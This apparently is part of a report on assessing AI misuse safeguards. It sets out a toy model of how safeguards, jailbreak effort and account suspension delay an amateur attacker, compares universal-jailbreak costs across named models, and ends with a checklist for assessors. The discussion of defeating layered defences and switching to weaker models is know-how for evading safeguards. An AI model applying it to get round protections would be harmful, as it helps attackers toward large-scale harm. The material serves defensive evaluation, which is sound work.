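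Clymer and colleagues put this into a formula for an amateur who wants to cause large-scale harm. Without safeguards, he gets Q useful answers a day, so r answers take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of work to get those r answers. His chance of success then follows

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p_with and p_without are his chances with and without safeguards after a given number of days. With safeguards, he takes longer to reach the same chance, and the risk falls to the extent that people like him would give up in the meantime.

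For example, suppose he needs 100 answers and would ask for five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards.

- If every answer takes three extra hours of jailbreaking, the safeguards add 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour days.
- If he finds one universal jailbreak in six hours and it works for all 100 answers, they add less than a day.
- If the company also suspends him after every ten answers, and each new account takes two days to arrange, he needs nine new accounts, which add 18 days.

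A six-hour barrier by itself barely slows a three-week project. Most of the protection in the last case comes from noticing what he is doing and making it hard for him to return. Doubling the time needed to find the jailbreak would add six hours, while doubling the time needed to get an account would add 18 days.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass their limit, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it covers only attacks that take an amateur at least two weeks.

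Hacking can be much quicker, since somebody who needs one working exploit may get it in a single session. Clymer and colleagues leave the problem open for such attacks. A company may therefore be able to justify next-day review of biology conversations but still need automatic suspension for hacking.

### Going to another model

An attacker who can't get past one company's layers can try another company's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the tests by Timm and colleagues, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking at $24 on Grok 4.5, compared with $58 overall. Finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

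If both models could do what the attacker wants, his real cost would be $24 or $58. Raising the higher figure to $28,000 would make no difference to him. Stronger safeguards on Fable matter most for abilities that only Fable and a few other models have, and they matter less as other models catch up.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already use. Governments could require it when they buy AI services. Failing would mean that people can jailbreak a model with techniques that other companies already stop, though passing wouldn't prove that the model is secure. The proposal seems useful for models that companies run on their own servers.

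Safeguards can do much less for open weights, because people who download a model can remove every layer discussed here. An assessor has to judge such a model by what it can do without safeguards.

### A checklist for an assessor

1. Who can use each version, and what did the company check? OpenAI's three levels for GPT-5.5 show that a company can answer this publicly.
2. How well does each layer do with the others switched off? Without the classifiers, the 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's test was 86%.
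3. How many attacks that pass one layer also pass the next, and did the testers aim at the whole system? McKenzie and colleagues got 71% where a standard attack got nothing.
4. What is the chance of success after 100 tries, and after 10,000? A rate of 1 in 8,000 per try becomes 71% by the end.
5. How long did experts need, what access did they have, and in which subject? The 5 hours and the 10 minutes that Davies reported were for the same model.
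6. How many flags lead to a suspension, and how long does it take to get back in? The test proposed by Clymer and colleagues measures the second part.
7. How long does it take to stop an attacker at three o'clock on a Sunday morning? A six-hour barrier needs an answer well under six hours if the harm can follow at once.
8. How often do the safeguards block or suspend honest specialists, and how quickly can those people get their access back? Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than text classifiers did.
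9. How long does the company keep logs, who can read them, and who receives the warnings? Anthropic's customers can have very different arrangements for the same model.
10. Does the company rerun every reported jailbreak on each new version? Kuszmar's complaint is a reason to ask.
11. Can an attacker get the same help from a less protected model or from open weights? The gap between $58 and $14,000 matters only if the answer is no.
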